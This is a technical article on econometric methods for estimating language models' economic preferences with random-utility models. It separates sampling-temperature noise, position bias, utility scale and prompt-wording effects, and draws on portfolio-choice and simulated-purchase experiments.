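# Separating preference from choice noise when fitting random-utility models to language-model outputs

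## Random-utility models and the choices of language models

A random-utility model is a statistical model of choice in which a chooser assigns each option a utility and takes the one with the highest utility. Each utility is the sum of a systematic part, which depends on what the option offers, and a random error. Since the 1970s, economists have fitted such models to people's choices between, for example, car, bus and subway to learn how travellers weigh time against cost. Language models now book, buy and invest for users, and researchers have begun to fit random-utility models to their answers. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) apply the split between systematic utility and error to such agents and cite studies of how language models trade money against waiting time, risk or walking distance.

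Fitting a random-utility model yields estimates such as a language model's degree of risk aversion or the price it would pay for a hotel room with a view. These estimates describe a preference only if the analyst has correctly divided the influences on the language model's choices between the systematic part of utility and the error term. That division is difficult because the answers also vary with the sampling settings, the order of the options and the wording of the question.

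### From prompt to letter

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask language models to choose between two annual portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (how widely returns spread around their average) of 10%. Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt asks for only the letter and ends with "I choose Option", so that the next piece of text is the answer.

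A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. After reading the prompt it computes a number u, the token score, for every token in its vocabulary. (Machine learning calls these scores logits; the logit model of economics, which comes below, is something else.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

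The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ, a positive number, is the sampling temperature. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. Some probability goes to tokens that are neither A nor B (about a quarter of it for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, in Buchanan and Foster's tests), and analysts usually count only the valid answers. Among those, the sum cancels and only the gap between two scores remains:

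log [P(A)/P(B)] = (u(A) − u(B)) / τ

The left-hand side is the log-odds gap. If A's score is 0.4 higher than the other option's, A gets 60% of the valid answers at τ = 1, 69% at τ = 0.5 and 55% at τ = 2. A's share approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated purchases, where temperatures below 1 over-represented the dominant brand and temperatures above 1 made market shares more even.

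### The random-utility model

The link to utility comes from an older literature that psychologists started. Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959 treated choice as probabilistic, so that the same person may choose differently from the same options. McFadden (1972) gave such models an economic basis in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. His individuals choose deterministically, and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know about the people and the options, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000) explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*.

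For two options the mathematics is short. Let the utilities be V(A) + ε(A) and V(B) + ε(B), where V is systematic utility and ε the error, and write d for V(A) − V(B). The chooser takes A when ε(B) is smaller than d + ε(A). Suppose that the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which an error stays below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Given ε(A) = x, A then wins with probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Averaging this over all values of x, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)), and substituting t = exp(−x), gives

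P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the binary logit model. Its log-odds are d, or d/s if the errors are s times as large. With more options, the same steps lead to a softmax over utilities. They also lead to a strong property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents the same formula under another name, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

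Normally distributed errors produce the probit model instead, in which P(A) = Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), which applies several such models to the training of language models, allows the normal errors to be correlated across options, which the logit model rules out. With two options, and with each model given its own scale, the logit and probit curves nearly coincide in the middle range and differ mainly where choices are close to certain.

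A good fit of the logit formula does not identify the source of the randomness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* also describes stochastic choice as the best response of a chooser with limited capacity to process information, and one version of that account yields the same softmax. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, noted that analysts can use, or misuse, the logit model without a theory of choice.

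Studies of language models disagree about where the randomness comes from. Buchanan and Foster attribute it to the sampling of tokens. They treat token scores as systematic utility and prove that the temperature τ then exactly sets the scale of a Gumbel error. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) runs its model at temperature zero and treats the error as unobserved variation across the dilemmas it poses, which is closer to McFadden's reading. The two studies could fit the same formula to the same model and still mean different things by noise, because setting the temperature to zero removes Buchanan and Foster's error but leaves the other error unchanged.

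### What choices can pin down

Utility has no natural zero. Adding ten to both V(A) and V(B) doesn't change their difference, so every choice probability stays the same. According to its manual, the statistics package Stata drops one intercept from its choice models for this reason. Utility also has no natural unit. Doubling all the utilities and the errors leaves d/s unchanged, so the choices stay the same.

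Analysts therefore pick a unit. Buchanan and Foster write V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in percent, β measures risk aversion, and R = σ² + μ² grows with the standard deviation σ. Because μ has a coefficient of one, the unit of utility is one percentage point of expected return. In the example, R is 125 for A and 544 for B, so V(A) − V(B) = −7 + 419β. B has the higher systematic utility for a chooser with β below 7/419, or about 0.0167. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of β for twelve models run from about 0.003 to 0.011, so all twelve would tend to choose B from this menu.

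A parameter is identified when no two of its values imply the same choice probabilities in the design used. A single menu yields only one log-odds gap, no matter how often it is repeated, so a researcher cannot use it to separate the utility difference from the size of the error. Menus that vary return and risk independently yield a separate slope for each, and the ratio of the two slopes identifies β regardless of the scale of the error.

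A parameter is set-identified when the data confine it to a range. Suppose a model with no noise or position habit picks B in the example. Its answer implies only that β lies below 0.0167. If the model switches to A when B's standard deviation is raised to 30%, β must also lie above 7/919, or about 0.0076. Further menus narrow the range, but no finite number of them shrinks it to a point. If the formula for V is unknown, the choices identify even less. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same utility-maximising choices equally well, and therefore estimates sets of utility functions. Choice probabilities also identify the sizes of utility differences up to a common factor, but only if the analyst assumes a form for the noise.

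Even an identified parameter can be estimated poorly if the data are few or uninformative. Buchanan and Foster took 20 draws per estimation menu from commercial models. With 20 draws, a 60% share has a standard error of 11 percentage points; with 2,000, it would be about one. Near-certain answers also carry little information about the slopes, because a logit fit weights each draw's information by P(A)·P(B), which is 0.24 at a 60% share and 0.001 at 99.9%. More draws or better-chosen menus solve this problem, but more draws from the same menus won't help if those menus fail to identify the parameter.

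### An equation for the log-odds gap

To connect the scores with preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that a token score is systematic utility times a constant, plus a term common to all tokens in the prompt, which cancels, and they allow for a fixed advantage of one position. Together with the softmax this gives

log [P(A)/P(B)] = (κ · [V(A) − V(B)] + b) / τ

- The log-odds gap on the left is the quantity that answers or token probabilities reveal.
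- V(A) − V(B) is the utility difference, and the preference parameters, such as β, sit inside it.
- κ, the utility scale, turns one unit of systematic utility into units of token score.
- b, the position term, favours a place in the list or a label whatever the option's content; a positive b favours the place and label of A.
- τ is the sampling temperature.

If τ is unknown, choices identify κ/τ but neither κ nor τ alone. Even with τ fixed at 1, choice shares can depend more on κ than on the difference in utility. Buchanan and Foster estimate κ at 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B and at 1.482 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. With b = 0 in the equation, their estimates give B a utility lead of about 3.2 points for Llama and 5.3 for Gemma. The implied share of B is 53% for Llama and more than 99.9% for Gemma. Someone who read these shares as strengths of preference would call Llama almost indifferent, although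 its estimated lead for B is worth about three points of return.

The equation is a hypothesis about the model. The division by τ follows from the softmax, but the architecture does not guarantee that κ is the same in every menu, that b is constant, or that V stays the same when an option's surroundings change. The hypothesis fits two-option menus rather well. Buchanan and Foster could read the token scores of seven models. After they averaged out position by showing each menu in both orders, return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in these models' score gaps. The scores are deterministic for a given prompt, so the unexplained variation is misfit rather than sampling noise.

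Results on other tests were worse. When the two options were the same portfolio, most models still heavily favoured one letter. The equation can account for that through b, but it cannot account for what happened when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two. Under IIA, the odds between the original two should have stayed the same. On an index where 1 means unchanged odds, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. The odds therefore shifted by a factor of roughly 15 at the lowest score and 1.2 at the highest. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, despite having the closest fit on two-option menus. Part of this comes from its large κ, which magnifies any given shift in utility, but a close fit on two-option menus still doesn't show that the equation holds for larger ones.

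### Three readings of a 60% share

Suppose that a model answers A in 60% of draws from the example menu, a log-odds gap of 0.41. This share could come from a weak preference for A with little noise, a strong preference for A with a lot of noise, or a habit of picking the first option regardless of content. The equation can fit all three explanations, but they predict different shares on new menus, as the table shows for one set of parameter values each.

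| Reading | β | κ/τ | b/τ | A's share, original menu | A's share, places swapped | A's share, B's standard deviation cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, little noise | 0.0177 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| Strong preference, much noise | 0.0264 | 0.1 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| First-option habit | any | 0 | 0.41 | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Swapping the positions of the options reveals the habit but doesn't distinguish the two preferences. Making B safer does distinguish them, because the weakly risk-averse model then nearly always chooses B, while the other chooses each option about half the time. An investor who delegated decisions based on the 60% figure would get very different portfolios in the three cases.

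*PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark of price, quality and brand preferences in booking agents, retested five language models whose picks had followed the option's position in the list, this time at a temperature of 0.7. Four of the five kept choosing by position. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, began to vary its picks, which could be mistaken for a preference, but most of the variation was noise on top of its position habit. A choice model fitted to the new answers found only a weak effect of price. Its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is zero when the attributes explain nothing) was 0.031, compared with 0.114 and 0.280 for two comparison language models that did respond to content.

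## Is sampling temperature the noise in a logit model?

The sampling temperature τ is the only term in the log-odds equation that a researcher can usually set by hand. Buchanan and Foster correctly prove that τ sets the scale of a Gumbel error for a single draw from a single prompt. Preference estimates pool many prompts, however, and experiments that vary the temperature suggest that τ accounts for only part of the noise in them.

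### The equivalence and its proof

Suppose that every token i in the vocabulary has the utility

U(i) = u(i) + τ · ε(i)

where u(i) is the token score and the errors ε(i) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Suppose also that the language model outputs the token with the highest utility. According to the theorem, each token then appears with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it at temperature τ.

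The proof extends the two-option derivation in the previous section. Fix the error of token i at x. Token i wins if every other token j has an error below x + (u(i) − u(j))/τ, and for a single rival this has probability exp(−exp(−x) · exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ)). The errors are independent, so the probabilities for all the rivals multiply and their exponents add. Averaging over x with the Gumbel density and substituting t = exp(−x) gives

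P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−tK) dt = 1/K, with K = Σ exp((u(j) − u(i))/τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including token i itself, whose term comes from the density. Written out, 1/K is the softmax formula.

This gives analysts of language models two advantages over analysts of human choices. First, the software fixes the distribution of the sampling error, whereas with people the Gumbel distribution is an assumption about unobserved influences. Second, in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the scores u directly instead of inferring them from choices. However, the theorem describes only the probabilities, and the software that produces them can pick a token with a single random number without computing a Gumbel error.

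### Why one menu proves nothing

A logit model can reproduce any strictly positive choice probabilities on a single menu by setting u(i) = τ · log p(i), which is log p(i) when τ = 1. It therefore fits the first-option habit from the previous section perfectly, with a score gap of 0.41, even though that habit involves no preference between portfolios. A probit model fits the same share equally well with a utility lead of 0.25 standard deviations.

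The logit model is testable only when it restricts choices across menus. If each option's systematic utility is the same in every menu and the utility scale κ is constant, log-odds gaps must add up. Suppose a language model without position effects chooses A over B in 88.1% of draws, a log-odds gap of 2, and B over C in 73.1%, a gap of 1. It must then choose A over C in 95.3% of draws, a gap of 3. A habit of favoring the first option listed fails this test. When A is listed before B, B before C and A before C, all three gaps are 0.41, but the third should be 0.81.

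Buchanan and Foster accept this limit and describe their rationality axioms as restrictions they impose and test, not as consequences of the architecture. They ran a weaker version of the adding-up test on sets of three portfolios where two comparisons implied the winner of the third. The predicted winner won in 86% of these sets for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in 96% to 100% for the other eleven models. This supports a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that the gaps have consistent sizes, which a logit model also requires.

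### Two slopes, one preference

All twelve models were publicly available in June 2026. Seven are open-weight, and five are commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None reasoned before giving its one-letter answer. Buchanan and Foster built a grid of 170 portfolios with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. An algorithm then picked pairs of portfolios whose differences in return and risk were large and only weakly correlated, leaving out pairs in which one portfolio was better on both counts. The open-weight models received 680 pairs and the commercial models 400, with each pair shown in both orders. Buchanan and Foster read the label scores of the open-weight models and sampled the commercial models' answers at τ = 1.

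The term R in V = μ − βR is the raw second moment of the return, that is, the average squared return. Write Δμ and ΔR for A's values minus B's. Substituting V into the equation for the log-odds gap gives

log [P(A)/P(B)] = (κ/τ) · Δμ − (κβ/τ) · ΔR + b/τ

A logit fit to sampled answers therefore estimates a slope of κ/τ on return and a slope of −κβ/τ on risk. Dividing the risk slope by the return slope and changing the sign gives β, because κ and τ cancel. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply slopes of 1.482 and −0.0066 at τ = 1. At τ = 2 the slopes should be 0.741 and −0.0033, and β is 0.0045 in both cases.

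The estimated utility scale, however, depends on τ. A score gap of 2 at τ = 1 produces the same shares as a gap of 4 at τ = 2, so a chat-window user who does not know τ cannot recover κ.

Buchanan and Foster point out that varying τ across menus does not help identify the parameters. The log-odds at one temperature determine the log-odds at every other, so the extra menus add no new equations. The position term b is also divided by τ, so changing the temperature cannot separate position from preference either.

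Temperature can still affect how precisely κ is estimated. The information that one draw carries about κ is proportional to P(A) · P(B)/τ². Doubling τ from 1 to 2 roughly halves this information when the score gap is 2, but multiplies it by about 37 when the gap is 10, because nearly every draw at τ = 1 then gives the same letter. A researcher who can only sample answers may therefore get a more precise estimate on lopsided menus by raising the temperature, provided that the score gap is divided by exactly τ.

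### When the division by τ is exact

For a score gap of 2, the log-odds are 4 at τ = 0.5, 2 at τ = 1 and 1 at τ = 2. The corresponding shares of A are 98.2%, 88.1% and 73.1%. If sampling is the only noise, both fitted slopes should fall in proportion to 1/τ and β should stay the same. Buchanan and Foster propose testing this as a robustness check but report no results for it.

For one fixed prompt and a plain softmax, the prediction holds by arithmetic. Checking it is informative when the researcher cannot see the provider's software, or when one fit combines many prompts. Two common features of the software can break the exact scaling.

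One is top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose again that the score gap is 2, with A and B the only possible tokens and p set to 0.85. If the software truncates after dividing by τ, it keeps both letters at τ = 2, because A's 73.1% is below 85%. At τ = 1, A alone has 88.1%, so the software discards B and A's share becomes 100%. Lowering τ from 2 to 1 therefore raises the log-odds from 1 to infinity instead of to 2. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 because no finite utilities can produce a share of zero.

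The other is that a label can correspond to several tokens, for example "A" with and without a space in front. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, seven tokens read as A and eight as B if spaces and capitalization are ignored. The probabilities of these forms add up, so the combined score of a label is τ · log Σ exp(u/τ), which depends on τ. Suppose A has two forms, each scoring 2 higher than B's only form. The log-odds are then 2/τ + log 2, or 4.69, 2.69 and 1.69 at the three temperatures. The extra 0.69 does not shrink as τ rises, so a researcher comparing temperatures could mistake it for a source of choice that sampling does not affect. The problem is negligible when one form of each label has nearly all of that label's probability.

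### Helzner's temperature sweeps

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, varied the temperature for the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fitted a softmax model of their choices. In the softmax model, a sensitivity α multiplies each option's subjective expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the chooser's own probabilities. With the utility scale fixed by its endpoints, α is the change in log-odds per unit of utility and corresponds to κ/τ in the equation above.

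Each model did two tasks. One was to choose which of several insurance claims to send to investigators, and the other was to choose among bets on urns with partly unknown contents, which paid between $0 and $3. Both tasks drew on a pool of 30 options. The model faced 100 decision problems with two to four options at each of five temperatures, and it saw each problem in three different orders, which gave 300 choices per temperature. GPT-4o ran at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, while Claude ran from 0 to 1 because 1 was the maximum in Anthropic's interface.

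The models wrote a short assessment of each option and then chose among the assessments rather than the raw descriptions. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026) gives an example with four claims, one of them for a $60,000 theft from a business with no forced entry, restricted key access and broken cameras. At temperature zero, GPT-4o picked this claim in all three orderings, so position did not drive that choice. Another program converted each assessment into 32 numbers for the statistical model. The choices gave little information about beliefs and utilities separately, but the method recovered α well in simulations.

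Helzner summarised each sweep by a straight-line slope, the change in α when the temperature rises by one unit.

| Model and task | Slope of α | 90% credible interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

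The results support an effect of temperature for GPT-4o in both tasks and for Claude in neither. Three alternative priors for α left this pattern unchanged. (Helzner's earlier write-ups give steeper slopes, such as −48 for GPT-4o on the urns, because the code in *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) divides a sample covariance by a population variance, which inflates a slope through five points by a quarter.)

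The Claude results do not rule out an effect of temperature. Helzner calculated that the insurance study could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 or more in magnitude, so it would probably have missed even a slope as large as GPT-4o's on the same task. The probability that GPT-4o's insurance slope is steeper than Claude's is 0.82, which suggests a difference between the models but falls well short of establishing one.

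A negative slope is also a much weaker claim than the 1/τ prediction. The table below gives the posterior medians for GPT-4o on the urns from *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*. For comparison, the third column gives the values obtained by applying the 1/τ rule to the estimate at τ = 0.3.

| τ | Estimated α (90% interval) | 1/τ rule | Sampling plus a fixed second source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
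| 0 | 110 (74 to 167) | infinite | 115 |
| 0.3 | 107 (73 to 164) | 107 | 107 |
| 0.7 | 100 (65 to 155) | 46 | 85 |
| 1.0 | 84 (57 to 126) | 32 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 52 (36 to 80) | 21 | 52 |

Under the 1/τ rule, α should drop to a fifth between τ = 0.3 and τ = 1.5, but it only halved. At the three highest temperatures, the rule's predictions fall below the intervals. Claude's urn estimates contradict the rule even more clearly. The median was 56 at τ = 0.2, so the rule predicts 11 at τ = 1, but the estimate there was 66, with an interval from 45 to 100. The Claude data therefore rule out the idea that temperature accounts for all the noise, but they can't show whether it has any effect.

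The last column of the table is a rough calculation that adds a second source of noise, one that does not change with temperature. The variances of independent errors add, so α becomes approximately κ/√(τ² + c²), where c is the size of the fixed noise expressed as an equivalent temperature. The estimates at 0.3 and 1.5 give c ≈ 0.77 and κ ≈ 88, and the formula's values for the other three temperatures fall inside Helzner's intervals. Five wide intervals cannot establish the formula, but it explains why α barely changes at low temperatures.

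The estimate of α at temperature zero suggests that the fixed noise in Helzner's model is partly misfit across decision problems. Sampling is switched off, but α remains finite because the fitted utilities fail to predict some of the choices. This misfit is close to McFadden's idea of influences that the analyst has not observed.

The experiment applied the temperature setting to the written assessments as well as to the final choice. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, an earlier report on GPT-4o and the insurance claims, lists several ways temperature could lower α. It could add noise to the final answer, disturb the steps before it, or alter the assessments that supply the statistical model's inputs. The experiment measures the combined effect of these. A cleaner test of the 1/τ rule would keep the assessments fixed and vary only the temperature of the final choice.

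### Preferences and scale across models

All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study faced the same kind of menu at the same temperature, but their coefficients aren't directly comparable because κ differs so much between them. The last column of the table is the slope on risk at τ = 1, computed from the other two. The slope is approximate for the commercial models because it is computed from a rounded β.

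| Model | κ | β | Slope on risk (−κβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | −0.0004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 | −0.0011 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 | −0.0008 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 | −0.0020 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | −0.0014 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 | −0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | −0.0027 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | −0.0016 |
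| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | −0.0020 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 | −0.0021 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | −0.0042 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | −0.0066 |

The scale κ varies by a factor of 38 and risk aversion β by a factor of about 4. Gemma 4 31B's slope on risk is 19 times Llama 3.1 8B's, entirely because its κ is larger. Its β is about half Llama's, so comparing the slopes would wrongly suggest that Gemma is more risk-averse. Choice shares can mislead even when preferences agree. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 4 31B have nearly the same β, but when one portfolio has a utility two points higher, Llama picks it in 58% of draws and Gemma in 95%.

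Econometricians call this the scale problem. The standard treatment is Swait and Louviere (1993), *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, which deals with human choices from different data sets. A logit fit sets the size of the error to a constant in each data set, so a group that chooses more erratically gets smaller coefficients on everything. If two groups have the same preferences and differ only in noise, one group's coefficients equal the other's multiplied by a single constant.

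Their test uses this proportionality. The analyst first fits the two data sets separately, then fits them together with common preferences and one free factor for the relative scale. If the joint fit is significantly worse, the preferences differ. The analyst tests whether the scales are equal only if the joint fit is not significantly worse. Buchanan and Foster's model has just two slopes, so proportional coefficients mean equal values of β.

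Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters by further training, offers more direct evidence that scale can change independently of preference. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same β, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. The estimated scales were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. An ordinary update to a commercial model might likewise make its choices more decisive without changing its trade-offs, and a user who tracked only choice shares could mistake this for a change in preference.

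### A scale that differs by prompt

So far κ has been a constant for each model, but Buchanan and Foster's robustness checks suggest that it can vary with the prompt's wording. When they repeated the experiment with "comparing" instead of "options" and "select" instead of "choose", the slope on risk shrank by 30% for Qwen 3 8B and by 57% for Ministral 3 8B. Qwen's κ fell from 0.311 to 0.186, while its β rose slightly, from 0.0031 to 0.0036. Ministral's κ rose a little, while its β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. The new wording mostly changed the scale in Qwen and the apparent preference in Ministral, and the slope on risk alone would not have revealed this difference.

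The choice of menus also affected the estimates. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs with random ones from the same grid, κ rose by 7% to 47% in all seven open-weight models, while β changed by no more than about 12%. The selected pairs had deliberately large differences in return and risk, so κ should be higher on the random pairs if score gaps grow less than proportionally with utility differences. The ratio β is more robust to this than κ, at least when both attributes vary widely within each set of menus.

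That last condition matters because a varying scale can also bias β. Suppose a model has β = 0.005 and an analyst uses two kinds of menu. Portfolios in the first kind differ only in return, by 4 points, and those in the second differ only in risk, with R differing by 400. The utility differences are 4 and 2. With κ = 0.5 on all menus, the log-odds are 2 and 1 in size, and the slopes give the correct β. Now let κ drop to 0.25 on the risk menus, perhaps because their descriptions are longer. The log-odds there shrink to 0.5, and the estimate of β falls to 0.0025, so the model appears half as risk-averse even though its preference has not changed. Taking more draws from these menus would not reveal the error.

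*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) analyses the general case, in which the noise can differ from prompt to prompt, for language models trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The probability that one response is chosen is a logistic function of the reward gap divided by a prompt-specific scale q. Binary choices identify only this ratio, because multiplying a prompt's rewards and its q by the same factor leaves all its choice probabilities unchanged.

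They also prove when outside information can break the tie. Suppose the analyst knows a margin m for each comparison, in fixed units of reward, and knows the score s = (reward gap − m)/q. For three responses compared in pairs, the reward gaps satisfy gap(1,2) + gap(2,3) = gap(1,3), so adding the first two scores and subtracting the score for (1,3) removes the unknown rewards:

s(1,2) + s(2,3) − s(1,3) = −[m(1,2) + m(2,3) − m(1,3)] / q

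If the margins are 1, 1 and 1, the bracket equals 1 and the equation determines q. If they are 1, 1 and 2, the bracket is zero and q can take any value. According to the theorem, margins identify the scale unless they can all be written as differences between fixed numbers attached to the responses. A single comparison between two different responses is never enough, and Khorasani and colleagues note that most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses. They therefore estimate one scale function for all prompts together and do not claim that it measures the true noise.

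In an economic experiment with only one question per scenario, the analyst cannot let the scale κ vary freely between scenarios and must assume either a common κ or a rule that links κ to features of the prompt. With several menus per scenario that vary return and risk independently, the analyst can estimate κ and β separately for each scenario and compare the estimates. This requires κ to stay constant within each scenario and the unit of utility to have the same meaning in all of them, as one percentage point of return does here.

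### Two readings of the probabilities at τ = 1

The equivalence theorem holds at every positive temperature, but most studies treat τ = 1 as special because the software uses the token scores unchanged at that temperature. Researchers can interpret the resulting distribution in two ways.

Buchanan and Foster interpret the variation in answers as decoding noise. On this reading, τ = 1 has no special status. Lowering the temperature removes noise, and the answer at τ near zero is the option the model prefers. A small κ means that the preference has little influence on the scores compared with the noise that sampling adds.

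The alternative reading starts from how language models learn. In the first phase of training, a model adjusts its scores so that its probabilities at τ = 1 match how often each continuation appears in its training data. If 60% of the relevant writers would answer A, a well-trained model should give A a probability of about 60%. On this reading, the log-odds gap of 0.41 describes the variety of answers in the text rather than any single chooser's preference, and a small κ means that the writers disagree. Lowering the temperature suppresses the minority's answer instead of removing noise, so that at τ near zero the model always gives the majority's answer.

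Later training blurs the distinction. Direct preference optimization, the method that Khorasani and colleagues extend, starts from a reference model and trains it on people's comparisons of responses. It defines the reward r of a response through the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For two possible answers this definition implies

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [P_ref(A)/P_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / λ

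where P_ref is the reference model's probability and λ is a constant that limits how far training moves the model. The log-odds gap of such a model is the sum of an inherited gap, which may largely reflect frequencies in text, and a reward gap that resembles a utility difference. The formula does not guarantee that r captures anyone's preference between portfolios, since the annotators may have judged essays or computer code. It does show that a token score can contain both ingredients at once, and that reading the final scores alone does not separate them.

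Choices from one menu fit both readings equally well, but changing the stakes could help distinguish them. In the earlier menu, A has a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and B has 12% and 20%. A writer who chooses without error picks A if their β exceeds 7/419. Suppose A now has 2% and 10%, and B has 16% and 26.2%. The differences in return and in R both double, so the threshold for β stays the same and every writer makes the same choice as before. If the model reproduces such a population, A's share stays at 60%. If the model has one utility function with a constant κ, and no position effect, the log-odds double and A's share rises to 69%.

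Buchanan and Foster did not run this comparison. They found that κ was higher on random menus, where the stakes were generally smaller, which hints that the gaps grow with the stakes but less than proportionally, a result between the two predictions. A population of writers who each choose with some error could produce that pattern, and so could a single utility function that is less sensitive to large differences than the formula for V assumes.

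## Repeated draws, token probabilities and reworded prompts

When a language model answers A in 60% of draws from one prompt, the answers vary only because the software samples tokens at random. Preference estimates combine many prompts, which adds two more sources of error. The utility formula fits some menus badly, and the model's probabilities change with the wording of the question. A random-utility model combines all three sources in one error term. More draws average out the sampling noise but don't reduce the misfit or the effect of wording.

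### Three sources of variation

For menu m in wording w, let g(m, w) be the log-odds gap that the model computes at a fixed temperature, net of the position term. It splits into

g(m, w) = fitted gap(m) + misfit(m) + wording effect(m, w)

The fitted gap is calculated from the utility formula, using parameters estimated from all wordings together. The misfit is the menu's average gap minus the fitted gap, and the wording effect is the difference between one wording's gap and that average. For a fixed prompt, an open-weight model computes the same gap every time. Draw noise enters only when the software uses that gap to draw a letter.

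| Data | Draw noise | Misfit | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many draws from one prompt | measured | hidden | hidden |
| Token probabilities from one prompt | absent | hidden | hidden |
| One draw from each of many menus | mixed with misfit | mixed with draw noise | hidden |
| Answers to many menus at temperature zero | absent | visible only in wrong predictions | hidden |
| Many draws from each of many menus | measured | measured | hidden |
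| Token probabilities from many menus | absent | measured | hidden |
| Token probabilities from many menus in several wordings | absent | measured | measured |

An analyst who uses only one wording cannot detect its effect from the data, because the effect is mixed into the estimated parameters and the misfit.

### What a repeated draw adds

Each draw from a fixed prompt independently returns A with probability p, which the model has already computed. The share of A in n draws has expected value p and standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), so it approaches p as n grows. A thousand draws from one prompt should therefore be treated as an estimate of one number, not as a thousand separate decisions. With an open-weight model, a single computation gives that number faster.

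*From Model Choice to Model Belief* measured how much slower the draws are, using simulated diaper purchases. Its prompt placed GPT-4o in a store and asked it to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. GPT-4o answered 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices, at τ = 1. It replied in free text, so the token that settled the choice came sixth on average, after words such as "I would choose". For each reply, the study recorded the option drawn at that token (the model choice) and the probabilities of the three options there, rescaled to add up to one (the model belief).

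The belief in a brand depends on the words before the choice, which differ between replies. Averaged over all possible openings, it still equals the brand's choice share, because the belief is by definition the probability of drawing that brand given the words so far. The proof requires the software to sample from the full vocabulary at τ = 1. At other temperatures the openings occur with different frequencies, so the average belief can change too.

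For a belief b in one brand, the variance of a choice splits into two parts:

Var(choice) = Var(b) + average of b(1 − b)

The second part is the random draw at the deciding token, and recording b removes it. Averaged over the 16 prices, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, so about 96% of the variation in choices came from that draw and 4% from the different openings. An analyst would need about 24 times as many choices as beliefs to estimate a market share with the same precision.

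Beliefs also required fewer replies than choices for estimating the price coefficient of a logit model, fitted to 13 of the 16 prices. With all the data, one extra cent lowered utility by 0.463. The study then drew small samples from the data 1,000 times and re-estimated the coefficient from each. Coming within 10% of the full-data value in 95% of the samples required 5 replies per price with beliefs and 93 with choices. Coming within 5% required 16 and 383, respectively.

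The standard errors from standard logit software do not reflect this gain, because the software treats each belief as one draw. With 100 replies per price, it gave a standard error of 0.026 for both kinds of data, but the standard deviation of the estimates across samples was 0.022 for choices and 0.005 for beliefs. An analyst who feeds probabilities into such software should compute the uncertainty by resampling.

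More replies do not always make predictions more accurate. At the three prices left out of the fit, predictions based on beliefs had a mean absolute error of 0.046 with either one reply or 1,000 replies per price. The error comes from the model's misfit to the data. Demand for Pampers rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents, perhaps because these are round numbers, and a utility that falls linearly with price cannot reproduce that rise.

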